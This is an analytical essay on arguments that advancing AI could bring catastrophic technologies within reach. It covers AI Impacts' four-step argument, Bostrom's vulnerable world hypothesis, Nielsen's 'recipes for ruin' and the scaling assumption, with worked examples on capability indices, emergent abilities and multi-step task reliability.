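# How arguments about AI risk link rising capability to dangerous technology

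## The argument that AI will bring dangerous technologies within reach

Some arguments about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) concern technologies that AI could help people build. A system that speeds up research in biology or engineering may also speed up harmful research, and one that gives expert help to anyone who asks may give it to people who want to do damage. Neither worry depends on the AI having its own goals or escaping human control. In these arguments, a dangerous technology is one that could cause mass harm if somebody misused it, mishandled it or deployed it in a conflict. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. By December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

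Katja Grace and two colleagues reduced the argument to four steps in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-run consequences of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster. In paraphrase, the steps are:

1. Some technologies other than AI would put humanity at risk if anyone developed them.
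2. AI will markedly speed up the development of such technologies.
3. AI will markedly widen access to them.
4. Developing AI therefore poses an existential risk.

Faster invention and wider access are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. For example, a government laboratory might use AI to invent a weapon that nobody else could build, while a chatbot might teach thousands of people a technique that specialists have known for decades. Both claims use the word "markedly" instead of a number, and much of the disagreement about the argument is over how much AI would speed up invention or widen access.

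### Faster invention

AI Impacts gives a longer version of the claim about invention. People can already foresee some technologies that might endanger humanity, such as molecular nanotechnology and engineered plagues. If a few examples come to mind, there are probably others that nobody has thought of. AI will hasten all of them, and a risk is more threatening the sooner people face it.

That last step needs support. Suppose AI doubled the pace of all research and inventions kept arriving in the same order. People would meet the same dangers in half the time, with the same protective inventions available when each one arrived. The danger per year would rise, but the danger per invention would stay the same unless something else, such as lawmaking or treaty negotiation, did not speed up too. AI Impacts lists a similar reply, that if AI supplies general mental labour, it should also speed up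 the work that reduces such risks.

Many stronger arguments add the scaling assumption, the premise that danger from technology rises more than in proportion to AI capability. On the invention route, this could happen in two ways. Each gain in capability might speed up research by more than the gain before it, or faster research might lead harmful technologies to outpace the protections against them. Supporters of the four-step argument need not accept either claim.

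AI Impacts also describes a version of the argument about accidents, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm. In this version, AI speeds up the discovery of very powerful technologies, and the more of them there are, the greater the chance that one goes catastrophically wrong.

### Wider access

Two of AI Impacts' versions concern who can use a technology. One takes its name from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a ruinous one. In the AI Impacts version, some possible technologies would give small groups extreme destructive power without giving anyone else a defence, and some people would like to destroy humanity or would risk doing so for other aims. Advanced AI may be such a technology or produce one.

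The other version of the argument is about labour. Large projects have always needed many people, which makes a project harder to carry out if most people would refuse to join it, and harder still if others would try to stop it. A plan for mass killing faces both problems. If AI could do most of the work, a handful of people could attempt what once took an organisation, without having to learn a secret or discover anything.

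Here the scaling assumption is about how the number of people who can carry out a project grows as its requirements fall. If each step down in the skill, money or manpower required adds about as many people as the step before, danger grows steadily. If each step adds more people than the last, danger grows faster than the requirements fall. AI Impacts quotes a 2023 warning by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". It is unclear from the word "greatly" which of the two patterns he had in mind.

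Researchers who test this route measure uplift, which is how much using AI raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with using other available help. If a novice would succeed 10% of the time with a search engine and 15% of the time with an AI system, the uplift is five percentage points. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the evidence in 2024, when the few available studies gave no clear sign that AI helped malicious actors more than the internet did. Bengio was judging that year's systems, and he added that larger future threats were hard to rule out.

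Invention and access can also compound. A crude measure of danger is the number of dangerous technologies multiplied by the number of people able to use each one. If doubling AI capability doubled both numbers, danger by this measure would rise fourfold. The calculation leaves out defence and assumes that no shortage of materials or practical skill limits either number. It therefore shows only that danger could grow faster than capability even if each number grew only in proportion to capability.

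### What "capability" measures

Anyone claiming that danger rises faster than capability needs a way to measure capability. Capability means what an AI system can do on defined tasks, not the effects it has in the world. Developers and outside testers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known scoring. A capability index combines many benchmark results into one number.

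Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a widely used index that combines 41 benchmarks. A model scores higher if it does well on harder tests, and Epoch infers how hard each test is from the results of models tested on several of them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

Epoch intends equal gaps on the index to mean equally impressive advances, but warns that other quantities people care about may not rise linearly with it. One example it gives is the "time horizon" reported by the evaluation group METR, which is roughly the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the twenty points between the two anchor models correspond to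 a sixteenfold increase. A danger that grew in proportion to time horizon would therefore rise exponentially when plotted against the index, so anyone who calls a rise in danger "disproportionate" needs to say which measure of capability they are using.

### How much danger the argument needs

The conclusion of the four-step argument is true if AI raises the risk of catastrophe by any amount. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this among their counterarguments. They write that the version about unpopular projects "poses an effect, but says nothing about its strength". They also write that it is unclear how far the chance of disaster rises in the vulnerable-world version, and that many technologies besides AI speed up progress. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarizes the same argument more briefly and lists two more objections. The first is that developing a catastrophic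 technology does not make its use highly likely. The second is that technologies bad enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. A supporter can accept much of this and still hold that AI adds some danger.

Some serious arguments require only that AI make weapons somewhat easier to get. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales treats wider access to weapons as one of several harms, which also include cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and unemployment. He argues that these harms could worsen one another until together they caused a catastrophe. He assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and he claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. He expects the combined harm to be much greater than the sum of the separate ones because of how they interact, but he makes no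 claim about how much danger each gain in capability adds.

Claims that the danger is urgent need further support. If danger rises in step with capability, each new generation of AI adds a moderate amount of trouble, and people get practice on smaller problems before they meet larger ones. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who takes the risk seriously, regards this as the best reply a sceptic can make. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a case where institutions caught up in time. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work. Nielsen expects such systems both to uncover ruinous technologies that might otherwise have taken centuries to find and to reduce the expertise and resources needed to build them.

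Nielsen answers the sceptic that institutions can keep up only if AI improves slowly enough, and he expects "a major discontinuity in individual capability" instead. This is the strongest form of the scaling assumption, in which danger jumps at some threshold of AI capability. In support, he recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The story is good evidence that experts can miss a jump, but it gives little reason to think AI will produce one. Without a jump, the sceptic's reply is still largely persuasive.

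A steep but steady rise could also overwhelm institutions. In that case, someone has to estimate how steep the rise is, and the four-step argument gives no estimate. Textbooks can omit one too. To explain why growing capabilities should worry anyone, Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, that "more capable AI systems create larger–scale risks". An accompanying diagram shows risk rising with capability, but its caption describes the curves as illustrative.

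### Where the argument came from

The claim about access is older than modern AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, made it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies he expected to dominate the twenty-first: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. He thought the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

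Self-replication gave Joy a separate reason to expect the damage to be large. A bomb goes off once, but an organism or a tiny machine that copies itself can multiply. He treated intelligent robots as one of three dangers and computing as an input to all of them, rather than casting AI as the inventor of the other technologies. His prediction depends heavily on knowledge "alone" being enough to do harm. If practical skill and materials still matter, knowledge can spread a long way before the ability to do harm does.

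The British astronomer Martin Rees made a related case in a 2003 book, and he bet that a single episode of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two wrote together, recounts their reasons. Rees held that rare, extreme events dominate the total risk, so decades of improvement are poor reassurance, and that even one successful attack is too many if its damage spreads around the world. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction, and that far fewer of them also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to bring it about. Widely available AI would affect the share of would-be attackers who are competent. In June 2021 the bet was still open, because its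 terms excluded natural pandemics and the two could not yet agree that Covid-19 was one.

Holden Karnofsky applied the argument to AI in 2016, when explaining why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, would make AI risk a priority. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that one of the main ways AI might transform the world is by enabling or accelerating other, enormously powerful technologies, and that in the wrong hands the damage could be "nearly limitless". Karnofsky added in brackets that the AI would have to cause *enough* acceleration of a powerful *enough* technology. Later, more confident arguments rely on the scaling assumption to meet this condition. Karnofsky left open whether it would be met, and he advised against letting misuse dominate people's thinking about AI any more than about other powerful technologies.

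### How often people state the assumption

Koçak, Puranam and Truong offer a rough count in *Why They Disagree* (2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They took 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme with many guests from AI and the sciences, and used a group of language models to break each guest's opinions about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

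The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Only four chains of reasoning, from three speakers, relied on the idea that the damage an AI system can do when it fails scales with its capability. That idea is about failures of the AI itself, and it does not imply that damage rises faster than capability. Three chains, from three speakers, relied on AI making destructive power cheaper and easier for malevolent people to obtain. Eleven chains, from ten speakers, relied on a broader story in which several kinds of technology outgrow human wisdom and oversight, and powerful tools reach people who cannot or will not use them safely. The most common pessimistic story, with fourteen chains, was about a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals.

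These numbers are small, and guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts. People also leave out what they take for granted. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers had left about a third of their causal premises unstated. The method tries to recover such premises, but it sorts chains by their main mechanism, so an assumption about scaling could go unnoticed in a chain sorted under a different mechanism. Few guests built their case on the assumption, but the count doesn't show how many believe it.

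Among the optimists, one speaker argued that language models add nothing meaningful to ordinary sources of information on biological weapons, and that the real obstacle is the need for practical expertise that AI cannot supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough and will follow this one. Six chains reached the opposite conclusion from the risk argument, that advanced AI would protect humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats. Koçak and colleagues traced opposing conclusions about existential risk back to the points where the reasoning first diverged. About two-thirds of these disagreements were about causation or about the future. Another 19 percent were about present facts, although factual statements made up nearly 39 percent of the premises.

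## What "disproportionately more dangerous" can mean

The claim that danger rises disproportionately with AI capability is about how much danger each gain in capability adds. In a proportional relation, equal gains in capability add equal amounts of danger. In an accelerating relation, each equal gain adds more danger than the one before it, and in a saturating relation each adds less. In a threshold relation, danger hardly changes until capability reaches a certain level, and then it jumps. The scaling assumption is that the relation is accelerating or has a threshold.

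An invented example shows how much these shapes can differ. Suppose capability is scored from 0 to 1 and danger from 0 to 100. On the accelerating curve, danger is 100 times the square of the capability score, and on the saturating curve it is 100 times the square root. The threshold is at a capability score of 0.6.

| Capability index | Proportional | Accelerating | Saturating | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
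| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 71 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 56 | 87 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All four curves start and finish at the same points. At the midpoint of the index, danger is 50 on the straight line, 25 on the accelerating curve (the square) and about 71 on the saturating curve (the square root). An accelerating relation can therefore mean less danger now than a proportional one. Over the last quarter of the index, however, danger rises by 44 points on the accelerating curve, 25 on the straight line and 13 on the saturating curve. Because the accelerating and threshold curves both stay low at first, seeing little harm so far is weak evidence against the scaling assumption.

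Danger also needs a definition. If it means the probability of a catastrophe, it cannot accelerate forever as capability rises, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

### Changing the units changes the shape

Suppose the makers of the index start publishing the square of each score. A system that scored 0.5 now scores 0.25, though its abilities haven't changed. Danger on the accelerating curve was 100 times the square of the old score, so it is now 100 times the new score, and the curve has become a straight line. The old straight line has become the square-root curve. A suitable rescaling of the scores can straighten any smooth curve that keeps rising.

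Relabelling the capability scale does not change which of two systems is more dangerous, and it cannot remove a true jump. If danger jumps from 0 to 100 at a single level of capability, stretching the scale moves the jump but does not make it gradual.

The same thing happens with real results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes early tests of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got 1% of the sums right. One with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Accuracy rose by one percentage point per billion added parameters between the first two models, and by less than half a point between the last two. Measured per doubling in size, however, the gain grew from about 6 points to about 19. Charts of such results usually space models by multiples of size, which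 helps explain why the improvement looked like a sudden leap.

"Disproportionate" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to measure capability. The usual measures include compute, task length, cost and test scores. The first three have units in which "twice as much" has a clear meaning, but test scores don't.

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, is easy to count. But it is an input, and developers learn to get more capability from the same amount. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that better training data may let an ability appear with less compute. A curve of danger against compute would therefore need redrawing every time methods improved.

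The units of a test score apply only to that test. A model that scores 60% has answered 60 of every 100 questions correctly, but how much ability separates 50% from 60% depends on which questions the test-makers chose. Every test also has a maximum score, so scores must level off near it even if ability keeps growing. A combined index such as Epoch AI's can avoid this limit by adding harder tests, but its makers still choose its units.

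Task length, as in METR's time horizon, is measured in human working time, so one task can be said to be twice as long as another. A system's time horizon depends on how often it must succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%, although both doubled about every seven months. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that some spatial puzzles take people moments and defeat AI, while AI quickly finishes rote mathematics that would take people an extremely long time. Human time therefore cannot account for every gain in capability. Data on human time are also scarce. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work on long tasks, checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks and found only one that gave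 a clear human time for each level of difficulty.

Cost could mean the price of having an AI system complete a given task. This measure suits the argument about wider access, because lack of money keeps some people from attempting a project. But prices also depend on chip supply and competition, so cost can fall without any change in capability.

Forecasters who write the yearly chance of catastrophe as a formula in capability have to choose a measure too.

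### Gaps between capability and control

Many warnings hold that AI capability is growing faster than people's ability to control it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the gap between the two as capability minus control. By definition, the gap widens if capability grows faster than control, but they stress that this is "not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control". Showing that would require measuring both.

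Subtraction also requires a common scale, and none exists. Rescaling each quantity to run from 0 to 1 does not make the two comparable, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the choice of scales and weights affects how fast the gap appears to change. Even on a shared scale, differences and ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose capability rises from 100 to 200 while control rises from 10 to 25. The difference grows from 90 to 175, which suggests that control is falling behind, but capability drops from ten times control to eight times, which suggests that control is catching up.

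Even on an agreed scale, a widening gap would not prove that control had become inadequate, since safeguards may have a margin to spare. A constant gap may have been unsafe from the start. If developers change their systems faster than testers can assess the changes, control may still be adequate because existing restrictions may cover the new behaviour. Sienicki and Sienicki would usually keep a separate requirement for each way that control could fail, because a single total could hide a missing safeguard behind improvements elsewhere.

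### How steady progress can produce a sudden change

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a system's chance of finishing a long task. If a task has 30 steps that must all go right, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task only 4% of the time (0.9^30). At 95% per step it will finish 21% of the time, and at 99% it will finish 74% of the time.

The task's success rate rises smoothly, but at an increasing rate, as each step becomes more reliable. At 80% reliability per step, the task succeeds about once in 800 attempts, and at 99.9% it succeeds 97% of the time. Each percentage point of reliability adds about 3 points of success between 90% and 95%, about 13 between 95% and 99%, and about 26 between 99% and 99.9%. If developers released only two systems, one at 90% and one at 99%, the change would look like a threshold.

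*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a system can finish at a given rate of success. For a success rate of one half, the number of steps is the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of the reliability per step. At that success rate, a system with 99% reliability can finish a task of about 69 steps, one with 99.5% can finish 138, and one with 99.75% can finish 277. Progress measured by reliability is slowing down, because each improvement is half the size of the one before, but each improvement still doubles the length of task the system can finish.

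These calculations assume that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened on the other steps, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions.

The assumption that one mistake is fatal fails when a system can correct its errors. Suppose a system finds and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes before they do any damage. A reliability of 90% per step is then equivalent to 99%, and the 30-step task succeeds 74% of the time instead of 4%. If the reliability before repairs rises to 95% and then 99%, success rises to 86% and then 97%. Most of the rise in success now comes at reliabilities below 90%, and progress from 90% to 99% makes only a moderate difference. But skill at repair may improve too. Moving from a system with 90% reliability and no ability to repair mistakes to one with 99% reliability that repairs nine in ten would raise success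 from 4% to 97%.

Easy retries also make the change less sharp. A system that succeeds 4% of the time has a nearly 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. This only helps someone who can tolerate the failures and tell which attempt worked.

Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption by giving language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as they received words from the list. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models trained to reason at length before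 answering.

Results on more realistic tasks are harder to interpret. Ord found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant rate of failure for each minute a human would need. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate fell during a task for every model. ("Hazard" in the title is the risk of failing at the task, not of catastrophe.)

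Differences in task difficulty could also explain Hamilton's pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 80%. The average reliability of 89.5% would predict about 4% success on 30-step tasks, but the true figure would be 37%, nearly all of it from the easy half. Failure would seem to become rarer as tasks went on, even though the rate never changed within any task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length cannot rule out this explanation, or even a failure rate that rises during each task. Zhao also ran four experiments with two reasoning models on an artificial task. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps shared by the short and long versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

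*The Horizon Gap* concludes that independent errors are "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It cites trials in which AI systems ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The 30-step figures are best treated as an explanation of how a steep rise can occur, since real success rates also depend on repairs, retries and whether mistakes cluster.

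### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small language models lacked it and larger ones had it. On a graph, performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. Their examples included arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might bring more of them.

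They also noted that a test requiring an exactly correct answer gives no credit for getting closer, so it may make gradual gains look like a leap. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because leaps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose among fixed answers.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in ability came mostly from the choice of score. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer has five tokens and all five must be right, its chance of being right is roughly the chance for one token raised to the fifth power, as in the 30-step task. Smooth progress on single tokens then looks abrupt on whole answers. This calculation assumes that each token's chance of being right is independent of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues admitted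 in a footnote that this is not true, but the resulting curves resembled the published ones.

They tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the leap became a steady improvement. When they set more problems, models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above chance. In a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other checked whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

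A pass mark can have the same effect without any chain of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets this out formally. Suppose a model's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the pass mark is 70. If the average score rises from 60 to 70 to 80 over three generations, the share of passes rises from 2% to 50% to 98%.

Partial credit can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. An all-or-nothing score may often be right for dangerous technology too, because a device that almost works may harm nobody. In that case, the sudden change in danger would be real even if the underlying progress was smooth. People could still predict the change if they knew which underlying score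 to track and the threshold for success.

Later work found evidence of sudden changes that do not depend on the scoring rule. In their survey, Berti and colleagues describe two studies, by Du and colleagues in 2024 and Gu and colleagues in 2025, in which sharp transitions remained under continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that appeared at the same time in several continuous measures. However, Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

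*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Training starts from random numbers, and researchers usually train only one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random start. On an addition task, most models either learned the general method or failed badly, and this split remained visible under a continuous score. As models grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually. A researcher with one model at each size could therefore see a leap or a smooth rise, depending on luck. No model below a certain size learned the method, but this true threshold was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

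Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar within training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Their models learned simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, abruptly and at unpredictable moments, and larger models learned them earlier on average. Each jump coincided with a change in which earlier words the model used. When the researchers copied the new pattern into a version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. The largest model had 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's size, so the results may not carry over to the systems that worry people most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

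The scaling assumption depends largely on how many abilities a danger requires and whether they arrive together. Danger could jump if it depends on a single ability that a model either has or lacks. If it builds up from many abilities that arrive at different times, the total could rise smoothly even though each ability arrived suddenly. A smooth trend in the odds that a model has an ability would be little help to a developer who can afford to train its largest model only once, because the developer would learn whether that model had the ability by testing it.

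## Whether further invention must eventually produce a ruinous technology

AI, however capable, can bring a ruinous technology within reach only if such a technology is possible. Much of the debate about whether one is starts from Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck, since they have not been especially careful about what they invent, and they have no way to undo an invention once it is made.

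### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard a bomb would be to make. A bomb turned out to need material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Persuading them not to publish would have meant telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have shut every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason, and it could not have rid the world of glass and metal. Bostrom expects that people would have destroyed many cities and the survivors would have lived under harsh surveillance or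 in civil war.

His vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. If technological development continues, he proposes, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for a world order with three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
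- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries have vital security interests at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many follow their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because a smaller disaster could justify drastic measures to prevent it. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention threatened human survival.

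He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
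| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who expect it to be beneficial cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Wider access to technology matters most for Type 1. Faster invention could expose a vulnerability of any type.

How easy a Type 1 technology must be to use before it could devastate civilisation depends on how much damage one success does. Bostrom imagines a technology that five semi-skilled people could use after a year of work. If it gave them one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if it gave them a biological agent that could kill billions, a single successful group anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation, which he would expect to last only a few years.

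Experts have made the kind of mistake that could lead to a Type 0 disaster. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the bomb yielded fifteen. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation about the bomb's yield and not the one about the atmosphere.

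Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He thinks the available evidence doesn't justify any confidence that it is false, which is a weaker claim than that it is probably true. He also thinks disaster would not be inevitable if it were true, because better policing and global governance could prevent it, or someone might invent a protective technology that removes the vulnerability.

The hypothesis describes a threshold in the level of technology, not in AI capability. Bostrom does not estimate where the threshold lies or how quickly AI would move people towards it.

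### What follows from the urn

Bostrom puts no numbers on the urn, but a hypothetical example shows how the risk accumulates. Suppose each invention has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, whatever came before it. The chance of drawing at least one in *n* inventions is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 inventions, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. On these assumptions, people who keep inventing will almost certainly draw a black ball eventually.

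The near-certainty of ruin comes from assuming that each draw has a fixed chance above zero of producing a black ball. If there is instead a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls, the total risk can never exceed 50%, however long people go on drawing. Each safe draw is also slight evidence that the urn is harmless. After 1,000 safe draws, the probability that the urn is the dangerous one falls from 50% to 27%. It is disputed how far people can apply this reasoning to their own past, because survivors would see only safe draws even if the urn were very dangerous.

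As noted earlier, speed alone raises the danger per year but not per invention. In the urn example, at a pace of ten inventions a year, 1,000 inventions take a century and the risk is about 1% a year. If AI doubles the pace, the same 1,000 inventions take fifty years and the risk is about 2% a year, but the total risk is still 63%. The yearly risk rises faster than the pace of invention only if something else changes too.

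Later inventions may be more dangerous than earlier ones. Suppose the chance of a black ball starts near zero and grows by the same small amount with each invention, so that the first 1,000 again carry a total risk of 63%. Over the first 25 years, the risk is 6% at ten inventions a year and 22% at twenty, so doubling the pace nearly quadruples the risk. If the chance per invention were fixed, the same doubling would raise the risk from 22% to 39%.

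AI might also direct research more effectively, so that a larger share of inventions are ruinous. If it doubled both the pace of invention and the chance that each invention is ruinous, the yearly risk would rise from about 1% to about 4%.

Finally, faster invention leaves less time to respond. Bostrom notes that some black balls might at first be difficult to use and need specialised equipment, which could give people several years to prepare. Suppose that fifty further inventions separate the first laboratory version of a technology from one that anybody can use, and that governments need four years to bring it under control. At ten inventions a year they have five years, but at twenty a year they have only two and a half. Doubling the pace would then turn a manageable danger into a disaster without changing which technologies are possible.

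### Nielsen's "recipes for ruin"

Michael Nielsen has done the most to explain why the search for new technology might become more dangerous. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap recipe that would let a person or small group of ordinary education and means do catastrophic damage. This is roughly what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably find one if discovery continues under existing institutions.

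*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that chance has tried hardly any of the possible arrangements of matter, because there are so many. This answers the common reassurance that if some easily reached arrangement could destroy the world, chance would have produced it during the Earth's long history. Someone who understands the physics can go straight to the promising arrangements instead of searching at random. People usually develop new weapons this way. The atomic bomb, for example, would have seemed absurd to anyone who knew nothing of relativity or particle physics.

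Nielsen also describes a planet whose sand is a reactive metal and whose air smothers ordinary fires. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would find the idea of one that consumed the whole surface ridiculous. But once they learned enough chemistry, any of them could start it. Nielsen had made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. He uses the example to argue that people could live in a vulnerable world for a long time without suspecting it.

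Directing research better does not by itself make it more dangerous. Most researchers are looking for something useful, and a better-directed search for medicines might turn up fewer unexpected dangers. Nielsen therefore also relies on the claim that deep understanding is dual use: the same knowledge serves both good and harmful ends. His example is quantum mechanics, which contributed to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also to nuclear weapons. He holds that people could not have had those benefits without the harm.

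The mathematician John von Neumann had made the same argument in a 1955 essay, "Can We Survive Technology?", which Nielsen quotes. Von Neumann wrote of useful and harmful techniques that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes another passage, in which he suggests that attempts to keep secret military science apart from open science worked for perhaps half a decade. He concluded that people could not suppress the dangerous branches of technology for long without ending technological progress.

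If Nielsen and von Neumann are right, harmful possibilities will grow along with useful ones, but both could grow at the same rate. If every deep discovery brought ten useful techniques and one harmful one, twice as many discoveries would bring twice as many of each. To show that the danger grows faster, Nielsen would have to show that harmful techniques become more common or easier to use as understanding deepens, and he offers this largely as a judgement. He writes that a detailed argument would mean "conveying an entire culture", because physicists and chemists acquire a sense, which economists, for example, usually lack, of how much power is hidden in nature.

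Nielsen also gives three reasons why detailed arguments are scarce. Any route to catastrophe that people can already describe is one they found without a superintelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe, and decent people hesitate to publish such routes. These reasons are reasonable, but they don't supply the missing evidence.

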